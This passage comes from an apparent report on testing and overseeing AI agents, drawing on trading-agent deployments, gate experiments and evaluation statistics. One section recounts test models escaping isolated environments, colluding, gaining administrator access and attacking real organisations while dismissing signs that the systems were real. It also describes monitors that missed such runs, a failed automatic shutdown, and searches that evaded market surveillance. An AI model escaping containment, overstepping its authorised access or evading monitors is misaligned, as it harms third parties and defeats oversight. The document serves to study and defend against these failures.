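Zhang kept reviewing the agent's rules after approval was no longer required. The agent added 19 rules without approval, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies at once, so the removals reflect at most eight separate judgements. A removal does not prove that a rule was bad, since Zhang may have reorganised a strategy for other reasons. A rule can trigger trades while it is in place, so removing it a week later protects less than rejecting it would have.

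A circuit breaker was meant to limit that risk. If the account fell too far below its peak, revisions would need approval again until Zhang reset the breaker. The account never fell that far, so the breaker remains untested.

It isn't possible to tell from these numbers which arrangement is safer, because the market changed between the two periods and six proposals is a very small sample. The approval rate for chat proposals may be high simply because they came out of conversations with the person who approved them.

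### Stop-losses that nobody had switched on

In AllPath's most instructive failure, the software went several days without checking the stop-losses of any of the four strategies in use. The code watches only strategies whose status is "active", and all four had the status "draft", though every page displayed them as normal. There was no bad proposal for the gates to refuse, because they examine orders and revisions, and a stop-loss that never fires produces neither. Zhang found the problem by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label to the display.

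In another incident, the broker's system returned a success code without an order number, so AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five single-use rules on trades that never happened. Zhang noticed this while reading the journal. The software also once showed the time of an order as the time of the purchase, which misled Zhang for 17 hours.

Zhang and Li list 20 defects and incidents. Adversarial review caught 13 before release, six appeared in operation, and one entry is a design decision. The reviewer had instructions to attack the software rather than just read it. One attack showed that approving an outdated proposal would have silently reversed a later tightening of a stop-loss.

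Code caught or contained three of the six incidents in operation, including a corrupt price from the data feed. Zhang found the other three, in which the software gave a false picture of what was happening. The list cannot be used to calculate a detection rate for adversarial review because it omits undiscovered defects.

The operator who made the approval decisions also helped write the study, and no money was at risk. Someone with savings in the account might check it more often or overrule the agent out of anxiety. The study is good evidence that these failures occur in a running system, but it covers one person for less than eight weeks.

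### Thousands of agents with real money

DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents, has published records of two much larger deployments. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first. In February and March 2026, users funded 3,505 accounts with about 5,000 ether, a cryptocurrency. For 21 days, each account's agent decided every few minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model and chose among 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends almost entirely on popularity.

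Users set five sliders, including ones for trading activity and trade size, and wrote a strategy in ordinary language. They could also pause the agent, but they could not place trades themselves.

Code outside the model enforced a maximum trade size, a list of permitted tokens, and a limit on how far the price could slip during a trade. The agent's credential let it swap tokens but not withdraw money or change settings. The software only turned the sliders and the written strategy into text in the prompt, so they were not enforced in the same way.

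The sliders still worked surprisingly well. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of their decisions, and those on the highest traded in 16.8%. The trade-size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% of the available money to about 95%. Prompt wording can therefore steer the average behaviour of a large group of agents, but only the code could guarantee that no single trade exceeded the maximum.

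Getting the wording right took 24 revisions over about three weeks before launch, and small changes had large effects:

- In 57% of decisions to sell, agents cited trading rules that did not exist. The rate fell to 3% after the team removed law-like wording and told agents that earlier decisions were not precedents.
- Moving one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. Agents also let fees put them off trading. Describing fees alongside typical price movements cut the share of decisions to wait that were based mainly on fees from 32.5% to below 10%.
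- Numbers meant as loose guidance became targets. At one point, agents on the highest activity setting traded less often than those on the middle one.

The team then froze the prompt and the software for the whole event. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports invented facts in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. Among decisions to wait, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%. The 3% measured before launch covered only invented rules in decisions to sell, so it is not directly comparable with these figures, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast.

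Agents also followed one another. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. The team had seen such herding in an earlier simulation with play money. The hard limits did not prevent herding because they applied to each account separately, as in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash.

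The April report's figure of 99.9% for successful transactions covers only trades that had already passed the software's checks, and leaves out malformed and rejected ones. It shows that approved trades went through, but doesn't measure whether they were sensible. Only 16.2% of accounts ended with a profit.

### What software settled and what prompts settled

The second fleet ran from June 2026, and the September report covers it up to mid-August. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, most of which started with $10,000 of pretend money. The agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on a price with borrowed money. If losses use up most of a trader's deposit, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

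Many of the agents' choices followed from their set-up. The agents saw a short list of tokens whose prices or trading volumes stood out, including the three biggest gainers. They chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two were in similar market conditions. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage, the ratio of the position to the deposit, by about 0.4. Median leverage was five regardless of market volatility, while the liquidation rate rose from 0.7% in the calmest conditions to 4.3% in the most volatile.

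Liquidations were also concentrated in one configuration. Agents that followed price trends and had the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

Barton and colleagues conclude that the system around the model matters more than the strategy text. Their data partly contradict this. When users specified a leverage in their text, agents followed it closely. The text also overrode the frequency slider in the second fleet, whereas the sliders usually took precedence in the first. But the first fleet's sliders were themselves text in a prompt, so the two reports do not cleanly separate the effects of software from those of wording.

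Live deployments provide stronger evidence that asking an agent to think about a risk does not limit the risk. One prompt required agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but it did not change the position sizes they chose. Agents that stated this distance had more liquidations than those that did not (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents were more likely to state it when they were already trading aggressively, so the calculation probably did not cause the extra liquidations.

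A mechanical rule did better in the researchers' estimates. Automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, with about 60% of that improvement coming from avoided liquidations. No version of the rule made the fleet profitable. The estimate assumes that selling does not move the price, an assumption that failed in Wang and Saxena's simulation when hundreds of agents used stop-loss orders on one stock.

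During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions opened without their protective order, because the software had exceeded a quota and did not try again. Opening the position and placing the protective order were separate steps, so the first could succeed when the second failed. Barton and colleagues recommend making them a single operation.

Most of this fleet's trades were simulated. The simulation left out price slippage and used a liquidation rule about half as strict as the exchange's, so real losses would probably have been larger. The laboratory also built the systems it was studying, though it has retracted three of its earlier findings and reports that the agents lost money.

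### Sealed tests with an open door

The most serious failures of 2026 happened during tests at AI laboratories. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to the title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

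The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the tests. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left them with access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not known about the break-ins.

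Anthropic's fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), adds a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a working monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

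In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it withdrew that judgement and blamed the models as well, for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing the task recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the record, adding clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model became more willing to admit that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

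Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The open network therefore both failed to stop the model and contributed to its belief that the attack was permitted.

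Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught them. The auto-mode classifier from Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from the auto-mode classifier, although the monitors also differ in other ways. The tests also replayed old records, which is easier than catching a new incident.

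Some tests had no clear limit to enforce. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents were deliberately given internet access. OpenAI reports that the agents had no explicit instructions about which uses were allowed, and that one of its models took two unauthorised actions.

### Cutting access

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and some of its training, then added a classifier. If an agent tries to probe or leave a test environment, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

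Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify the block before each evaluation. Prompts should also state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the network turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead the model to conclude that what it sees is not real.

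OpenAI made similar cuts in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also tightened network restrictions, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Many training and testing jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments.

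These measures did not prevent another failure about a month later. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

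OpenAI then rebuilt the environment to work offline and had its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October) lists the weaknesses the models found, including ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) sets out different safeguards for each of three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse once it is public.

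### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a model can continue only if the software that runs it keeps granting its requests to generate more text. When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, Control Room marks the job as ended, and the software refuses its next request. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking on every request.

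Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the job, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. The run in the September incident lasted nearly three hours. It would have ended in less than 19 minutes if an alarm had gone off after 15 minutes, someone had acknowledged it three minutes later and the stop had worked. Almost all of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem. Halting a model's output also cannot recall a request it has already sent, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's data.

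### Telling whether a limit is in force

A working limit and a missing one can leave the same record until something goes wrong. AllPath's code rejected none of the 56 automatic revisions, but the log would have contained the same zero if the code's checks had been broken. Anthropic's tests ran for months on an open network without any error message, because an open connection doesn't produce one.

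A limit can also be switched on and still have no effect. One AllPath strategy capped position size at 12, meaning 12% of the portfolio. The software measured positions as fractions, so the cap was effectively 1,200%, which no purchase could have reached. The agent's nightly review found the error, and Zhang approved the correction.

Conversely, an agent can keep acting on an instruction after it has been withdrawn. One agent in DX Research Group's second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and was still citing it three weeks later.

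Some of the settings looked correct, so reading them would not have exposed all of these problems. Checking what actually happens is more reliable. AllPath now treats a broker reply without an order number as an error. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model try to escape from the test environment before an evaluation starts, under close supervision and with no internet connection.

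If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers until the service is restored, which makes this kind of failure hard to miss. But it also means that a fault in one system can stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. That may be acceptable for research, which can resume later, but stopping an agent while it is moving a customer's money would raise the same problem as any other badly timed halt.

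## How should an oversight design be tested?

A sound test finds limits that are not in force, like those in the live deployments, before the agent has real money or data to lose. It has eight steps:

1. State which actions must never occur.
2. Check that every control in the design exists in the running code.
3. Measure how well the agent does its normal work, with and without the controls.
4. Measure how often harmful actions get through.
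5. Break components on purpose.
6. Remove one mechanism at a time to see what each contributes.
7. Repeat the runs.
8. Watch real use.

The code check comes early because there is no point measuring a control that the software never calls. Tests on normal work come before tests on harmful cases because avoiding all action is no substitute for useful safety, according to *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that lack key facts.

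### Stating what must never happen

A tester needs rules that software can check against a record, such as "refunds go only to the account that paid". The rules must cover the arguments of a tool call as well as the choice of tool. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a transfer to an outdated account number, which a filter that reads only the agent's text would miss.

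The rules should also list steps the agent must not skip. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), leaving out a required tool call accounted for 52–57% of the stronger models' failures. A tester who counted only forbidden actions would miss all of these failures.

Each rule also needs a weight, because sending $10,000 to the wrong account is worse than sending an unnecessary notification. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found only two that weight failures by severity.

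### Checking that the control exists

Wang and Saxena first rated 15 academic trading designs from their papers, then audited the seven that had released code. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check each system three times for evidence of every control, citing the file and line. The runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and a separate reading of the source code settled the other seven. Ordinary pattern-matching software also searched for code that places orders, runs programs or limits risk.

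None of the seven systems enforces a loss or position limit outside the model, but two contain something that looks like a stop-loss. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field that the model fills in when it writes its report, and FinAgent has a stop-loss strategy that the program never calls. Someone who only searched the code for the term could have counted both as controls.

Each system's paper and code were rated on nine properties, and the two ratings matched in 39 of 63 cases. The code did better than the paper in 21 cases and worse in three. Ten of the 21 better ratings arose because none of the releases can place an order, so the risk of misuse returns as soon as somebody connects the software to a brokerage account. All three worse ratings belong to QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that the released code does not contain.

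A tester should trigger each control as well as read its code, for instance by requesting a $501 refund from a test account with a $500 cap. Reading the code cannot establish that a control works once the system is running. AllPath's position cap was in the code, but a mistake about units made it 100 times too loose.

### TradeGauntlet: what a gate prevents and what it costs

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested controls on trading agents in a simulated market. They separately measured how often software flagged suspicious trading, how much of it the gates prevented, and how much legitimate trading the gates also prevented.

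Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each, making a decision every minute. They had legitimate tasks. In some sessions, the agent had to buy 40 lots, or units, of a stock cheaply. In others, it acted as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. In half of the sessions, the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

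The researchers ran the same market conditions with the gates on and off. The basic gate limits the size of each order, allows orders at no more than two prices on each side, and refuses any order that would trade against one of the agent's own. The full gate also caps the total of waiting orders on each side. Surveillance software then raised a conduct alert if the agent's orders matched one of four suspicious patterns.

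Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. The table shows the market-making sessions with no gate and with the full gate.

| Model | Prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task only | Off | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task only | Full | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | With reminder | Off | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | With reminder | Full | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
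| Haiku 5.5 | Task only | Off | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Task only | Full | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | With reminder | Off | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | With reminder | Full | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Every alert was for a self-match, in which the agent traded with itself. The full gate eliminated these alerts but reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15%. The gate refused 89 of Sonnet's orders, of which 16 would have been self-matches and 63 broke the limit on the number of prices. Yet in the sessions without a gate, no agent triggered the alert for spreading orders over several prices. That limit therefore had nothing to prevent in these sessions, though it might still be useful against a trader who intends to manipulate the market.

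The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku traded 2.8 fewer lots per session with the reminder, which had no detectable effect on its alerts. A team that changes its model should therefore retest its prompt.

#### When zero alerts prove nothing

The gate refuses every order that would cause a self-match, so the self-match alert cannot go off while the gate is on. The zeros in the table show that the gate works, but they don't show that the agent behaves better or that the surveillance software is accurate.

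Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for the cap on waiting orders. Let *d* be the number of lots normally on offer at the best price. The gate keeps the agent's total waiting orders at or below *m* × *d*, and the surveillance software raises an alert at *k* × *d*. If *m* is less than *k*, as in TradeGauntlet, where *m* is 2 and *k* is 3, the alert can never go off. A scripted trader triggered this alert in all 40 sessions without the cap and in none with it. A tester therefore has to measure the surveillance software's accuracy on orders that have not passed through the gate.

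The surveillance rules also need testing on honest traders whose habits resemble the suspicious patterns. One market maker that replaced its offers every three minutes triggered alerts in 34 of 40 sessions, while another that replaced them every five minutes triggered none. An honest trader that only buys would have been a poor test because it could not have triggered three of the four patterns, which require trades on both sides.

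These results come from a simulation with one stock, one account and two models from the same company. Nandi and colleagues built the market, the honest traders and the surveillance rules themselves, and they do not claim that the controls would detect manipulation in a real market.

### Why a fixed test set is too easy

Running a fixed set of attacks shows how often a gate fails on those attacks. A determined adversary needs only one attack that works, and can drop those that fail and vary those that nearly succeed, so their success rate can be far higher than the average on the fixed set.

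In TradeGauntlet, one scripted manipulation, run without a gate, triggered an alert in all 100 test sessions. Nandi and colleagues then had a search program try 80 variations for each of 24 combinations of gate and market, and penalised it for every alert. They tested the best variation from each search in 100 new sessions, and none of these 2,400 sessions raised a conduct alert. In the setting where the scripted manipulation was always caught, the search found a variation that kept 81% of the scripted version's advantage. Some of the other searches found no worthwhile manipulation, so the lack of alerts does not mean that all 24 manipulations succeeded.

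A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker. Its training examples came from the same family of manipulations, so catching all of them does not show how well it would detect other kinds.

The adversary should practise in the conditions it will face. When the researchers replaced the calm simulated prices with real ones, the variations that had escaped notice without a gate triggered alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 sessions. After a new search on real prices, alerts fell to three or four sessions. Stopping before that search would have made the surveillance look much better than it was.

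Testers should also check that the adversary tried to attack. Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet 5.5 to take over from the search program, and it refused in all 240 rounds. Those rounds did not test the gates, because no attack took place.

Fixed tests miss unsafe behavior even when nobody is attacking the agent. Chen and colleagues turned the unsafe cases in three benchmarks into short safety rules and added the rules to the agents' prompts. They then had a model invent new tasks for the same tools, with users whose requests were harmless or ambiguous. The agent acted unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases, even with every rule in its prompt. Some of these failures may be due to agents ignoring the rules rather than to gaps in the benchmarks, since instructions in a prompt are not hard limits. The figure also depends on a model's judgment of which actions were unsafe. But the number of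 uncovered cases kept growing as the researchers generated more tasks, so a longer fixed list would not have closed the gap permanently.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a gate stops every harmful action in 300 independent trials. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)^300.

A gate that misses 1% of harmful actions has a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%, of passing a 300-trial test without a miss, so the test cannot confidently rule out a miss rate just below 1%. In general, *n* trials without a miss rule out miss rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 such trials.

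Many tests are much smaller. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on 50 cases from InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark, and ten had no failures. The 95% confidence interval for each of those ten still included failure rates of up to 7%.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 results, but the repeats will not reveal a weakness in the gate that none of the 30 tasks exposes.

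False blocks need an even larger test, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million actions are dangerous, and that a gate catches 89% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

- **Real blocks:** 100 × 0.89 = 89
- **Missed dangers:** 100 − 89 = 11
- **False blocks:** 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The gate interrupts legitimate work about 112 times for each dangerous action it stops, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct. A person who spent 30 seconds on each false block would need 83 hours to get through them all.

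A typical test, with 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless actions, would not reveal this problem. The same gate would make 890 correct blocks and ten false ones, so 99% of its blocks would be correct. The gate's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the mix of actions differs. A tester should therefore report the two rates separately and apply them to the mix expected in real use. In the earlier example, false blocks would outnumber correct ones unless the false-block rate were below 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 34,000 harmless actions with no false blocks.

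### Breaking and removing parts

Some defects appear only when something else fails. For the refund gate described earlier, a tester could cause these faults and check the result:

- **The order database stops responding:** no refund goes out, and the agent receives the reason.
- **The payment provider never confirms a payment:** the money still counts towards the daily cap.
- **Two requests arrive at the same moment:** the cap counts both.
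- **The gate crashes:** no refunds go out until it restarts.
- **The halt triggers during a refund:** that refund finishes, and no new one starts.

Tests of this kind helped Jing find four defects that a review of the design had missed. An emergency stop also needs to be tested in a drill, as the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September showed.

Partial failures are also worth testing. Wang and Saxena's false headline still caused crashes when the check on news sources failed for only some agents.

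Removing one mechanism at a time shows which one causes a benefit or a drawback. TradeGauntlet's gates can also include a throttle, which stops an account from placing new orders if it has recently cancelled more than 90% of its orders. With the full gate and the throttle, a scripted large market maker traded 50.9 lots per session, compared with 59.5 without any gate. When Nandi and colleagues removed only the throttle, it traded 59.1 lots, so the throttle caused nearly all of the drop in trading. Someone looking only at the log of refused orders would have blamed the size cap instead, because in a similar set of sessions the cap refused 20 orders per session and the throttle only seven.

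Session length also affects the results. The full gate and throttle reduced the market maker's trading by 14% in 12-minute sessions. The reduction rose to 75% in one-hour sessions because the throttle kept coming back on. A team that tested only the short sessions would have badly underestimated the reduction.

### Repeating the runs

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output repeatable. A two-point drop in performance in one run with a new gate may therefore be noise.

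*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites earlier work which found that detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs, and a one-point difference about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

Two measures describe how consistent an agent is. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^*k* for that task is

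C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has a pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent that solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last figure would have been 0.344^5, or about 0.5%, so its success rate must have varied widely between tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats differences between tasks separately from differences between runs of the same task. More runs improve the estimate for each task, but better predicting how the agent will do on new tasks requires testing it on more tasks.

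An agent's average score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall score barely changed across five identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. For oversight, pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs, is more useful than an average, because an agent that deletes the wrong database in one run out of five is unsafe even if the other four runs succeed.

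### What common benchmarks leave out

Most published benchmarks cover only part of this procedure. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 run in simplified test environments and 24 report safety without measuring useful work. Without that measurement, an agent may appear safe because it is too weak to complete a harmful task, and become dangerous as it improves. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industry, adds that general benchmarks mainly score whether an agent finishes its task and do not check whether each action is acceptable under the field's safety rules.

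None of the 40 benchmarks systematically measures how an agent's safety declines over long use. For example, when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software may summarise it and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues recommend testing each agent over at least ten sessions.

An agent's effects on others are also hard to see when it is tested alone. Wang and Saxena point out that benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether one agent completes or refuses one task, but not how its action affects the next agent. Each agent in their simulated crash could have passed such a test. Nine of the 40 benchmarks involve several agents, but none tests how one agent's failure spreads to others in a live system.

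The choice of benchmark can also change which model looks safest. Li and colleagues ranked 11 models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no more than chance would produce. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on harmful requests and the safest on AgentDojo. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks measure different dangers. A scoring problem may also explain part of it, since three of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, failed every AgentDojo case, while Wang and Saxena cite a rate of 10.7% for Opus 4.6 on another prompt-injection benchmark. A company choosing a model should test for the danger it faces rather than rely on a general safety ranking.

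None of the 40 benchmarks has had its results checked against real incidents, which is one reason to keep testing after launch. A useful log records what the agent attempted, why the gate allowed or refused it, what happened next and whether an alert went off. In *ProofAgent Harness*, Bousetouane (2026) argues that developers need to trace each failure to a particular turn in the conversation, because they can't work out what to fix from an overall score. Bousetouane works for a company that develops this kind of testing software, but the PocketOS case supports the argument. Knowing that the agent had first searched unrelated files for a token was more useful than knowing that it had deleted a database.

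Operators can compare the false blocks and completed tasks in the log with the test results. A large difference means the test cases did not resemble the real work. Operators can also turn each incident into a test case and rerun it whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

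## How far do lessons from one field carry over to another?

Most experiments on overseeing agents use coding, simulated customer service or trading, but companies also want agents for prescribing, legal drafting and payments. Few studies directly test whether a result from one field holds in another. Even within trading, Barton and colleagues, who ran 3,505 agents with real money, left tests on other assets and venues to later work.

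The field a lesson comes from is a poor guide to where else it will apply. Akinwande and colleagues found that splitting a checklist helped their judges with research, legal work and clinical trials, but only when the list was too long for the judge. A designer therefore needs to know which conditions made a mechanism work and whether the new setting meets them.

### What has to match

Six conditions matter most:

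- **Whether the action can be undone.** Railway's 48-hour delay can rescue a deleted volume because the data still exist. A hospital cannot take back an injected drug.
- **How fast harm arrives.** Anthropic's runaway test agents ran for at least ten hours, long enough for a person to step in. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.
- **Who writes what the agent reads.** A low error rate on a company's own files says little about an agent that reads documents from an opponent.
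- **Whether anyone can check the result.** Hidden tests helped coding agents repair their mistakes within minutes. No test can show on the same day whether a blood-pressure drug was the right choice.
- **How far one agent's output affects others.** Hundreds of trading agents can crash a market because each sale moves a price that all of them read. Refund agents at two unrelated shops have no such link.
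- **Whether a safe stopped state exists.** A trading agent that stops still holds its shares, which is often acceptable. If an agent that adjusts a patient's drip stops, the drip may keep running at the wrong rate.

### Seven fields compared

Wang and Saxena rated seven fields on six properties that overlap with this list. A "high" rating means the property makes a compromised or misled agent more dangerous.

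| Property | Trading | Cryptocurrency | Software engineering | Healthcare | Law | Payments and commerce | Scientific laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo | High | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Outsiders write the inputs | High | High | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Fast harm | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Affects others | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
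| Harm hard to notice | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Relies on the model alone for safety | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, based on published work and existing deployments. The researchers disclose that Claude drafted portions of the sections containing the comparison of fields, under their direction. They give a short reason for each rating, but no rule for telling "medium" from "high". Such ratings can vary even with detailed written criteria. When a model used Wang and Saxena's criteria to rate five trading designs, it disagreed with the human raters on 24 of 45 ratings.

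A single rating for a whole field hides large differences within it. Software engineering gets "medium" for speed because automated pipelines release changes within minutes, yet PocketOS lost its database in seconds. Law gets "low" because court deadlines are measured in days, but emailing a confidential document to the other side causes harm immediately. A company would learn more by rating each action its agent can take.

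The table also has no row for whether the agent can stop safely. Trading and healthcare both score "high" for actions that are hard to undo, so a designer might copy a trading halt into a hospital system without asking what happens to patients when the agent stops.

The comparison is more useful for deciding which control to build first. Wang and Saxena recommend an automatic stop where harm happens quickly, and separating instructions from data where adversaries write the inputs. Where harm is hard to notice, they recommend checking the agent's work against known outcomes and replaying incidents afterward. By that reasoning, a law firm should guard against instructions in the opposing side's documents before it builds an automatic stop that reacts within a second.

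### Controls that the professions already had

Trading firms faced rules on automated orders long before language models, and Wang and Saxena cite two. In the US, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the EU, the regulation RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to keep a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which found that 72% of US banks lack either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

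The SEC first enforced its rule after an accident at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 customer orders, Knight's software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The mistaken orders began when code for a function that Knight had abandoned years earlier became active again on one server. The SEC found that the firm's controls had not stopped the orders before they reached the market.

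A limit based only on counting orders could have stopped this flood, without any knowledge of markets. Trading software often splits a large order into many small ones, so suppose the limit allowed 100 outgoing orders for each customer order, or 21,200 in all. At the average rate of about 1,500 orders a second, Knight's software would have reached it in roughly 14 seconds. The same kind of limit would work for an agent that sends emails or issues refunds. But Knight's case also shows that legally requiring a control does not guarantee that it works.

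Hospital prescribing software can refuse a dose outside the permitted range, and a pharmacist reviews the order separately. Wang and Saxena cite evidence that such dose checks reduce medication errors. They advise hospitals to keep these controls between the agent and the patient, because somebody can talk an agent out of a dose limit that exists only in its prompt. The pharmacist is a weaker safeguard than the software, because pharmacists too can develop approval fatigue.

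Lawyers have to answer for what they sign. A US court penalised lawyers who had filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and stressed their existing duty to make sure that filings are accurate. That duty can take a lot of work. In one evaluation, commercial legal research tools gave false information in 17% to 33% of queries. Newer tools may do better, but at the lower rate, if errors were independent, the chance of at least one in ten queries would be

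1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 84%.

Part of this check could become a hard limit, with software that looks up each cited case and blocks the brief from being filed until every citation has a match. A lawyer would still have to decide whether each case supports the argument.

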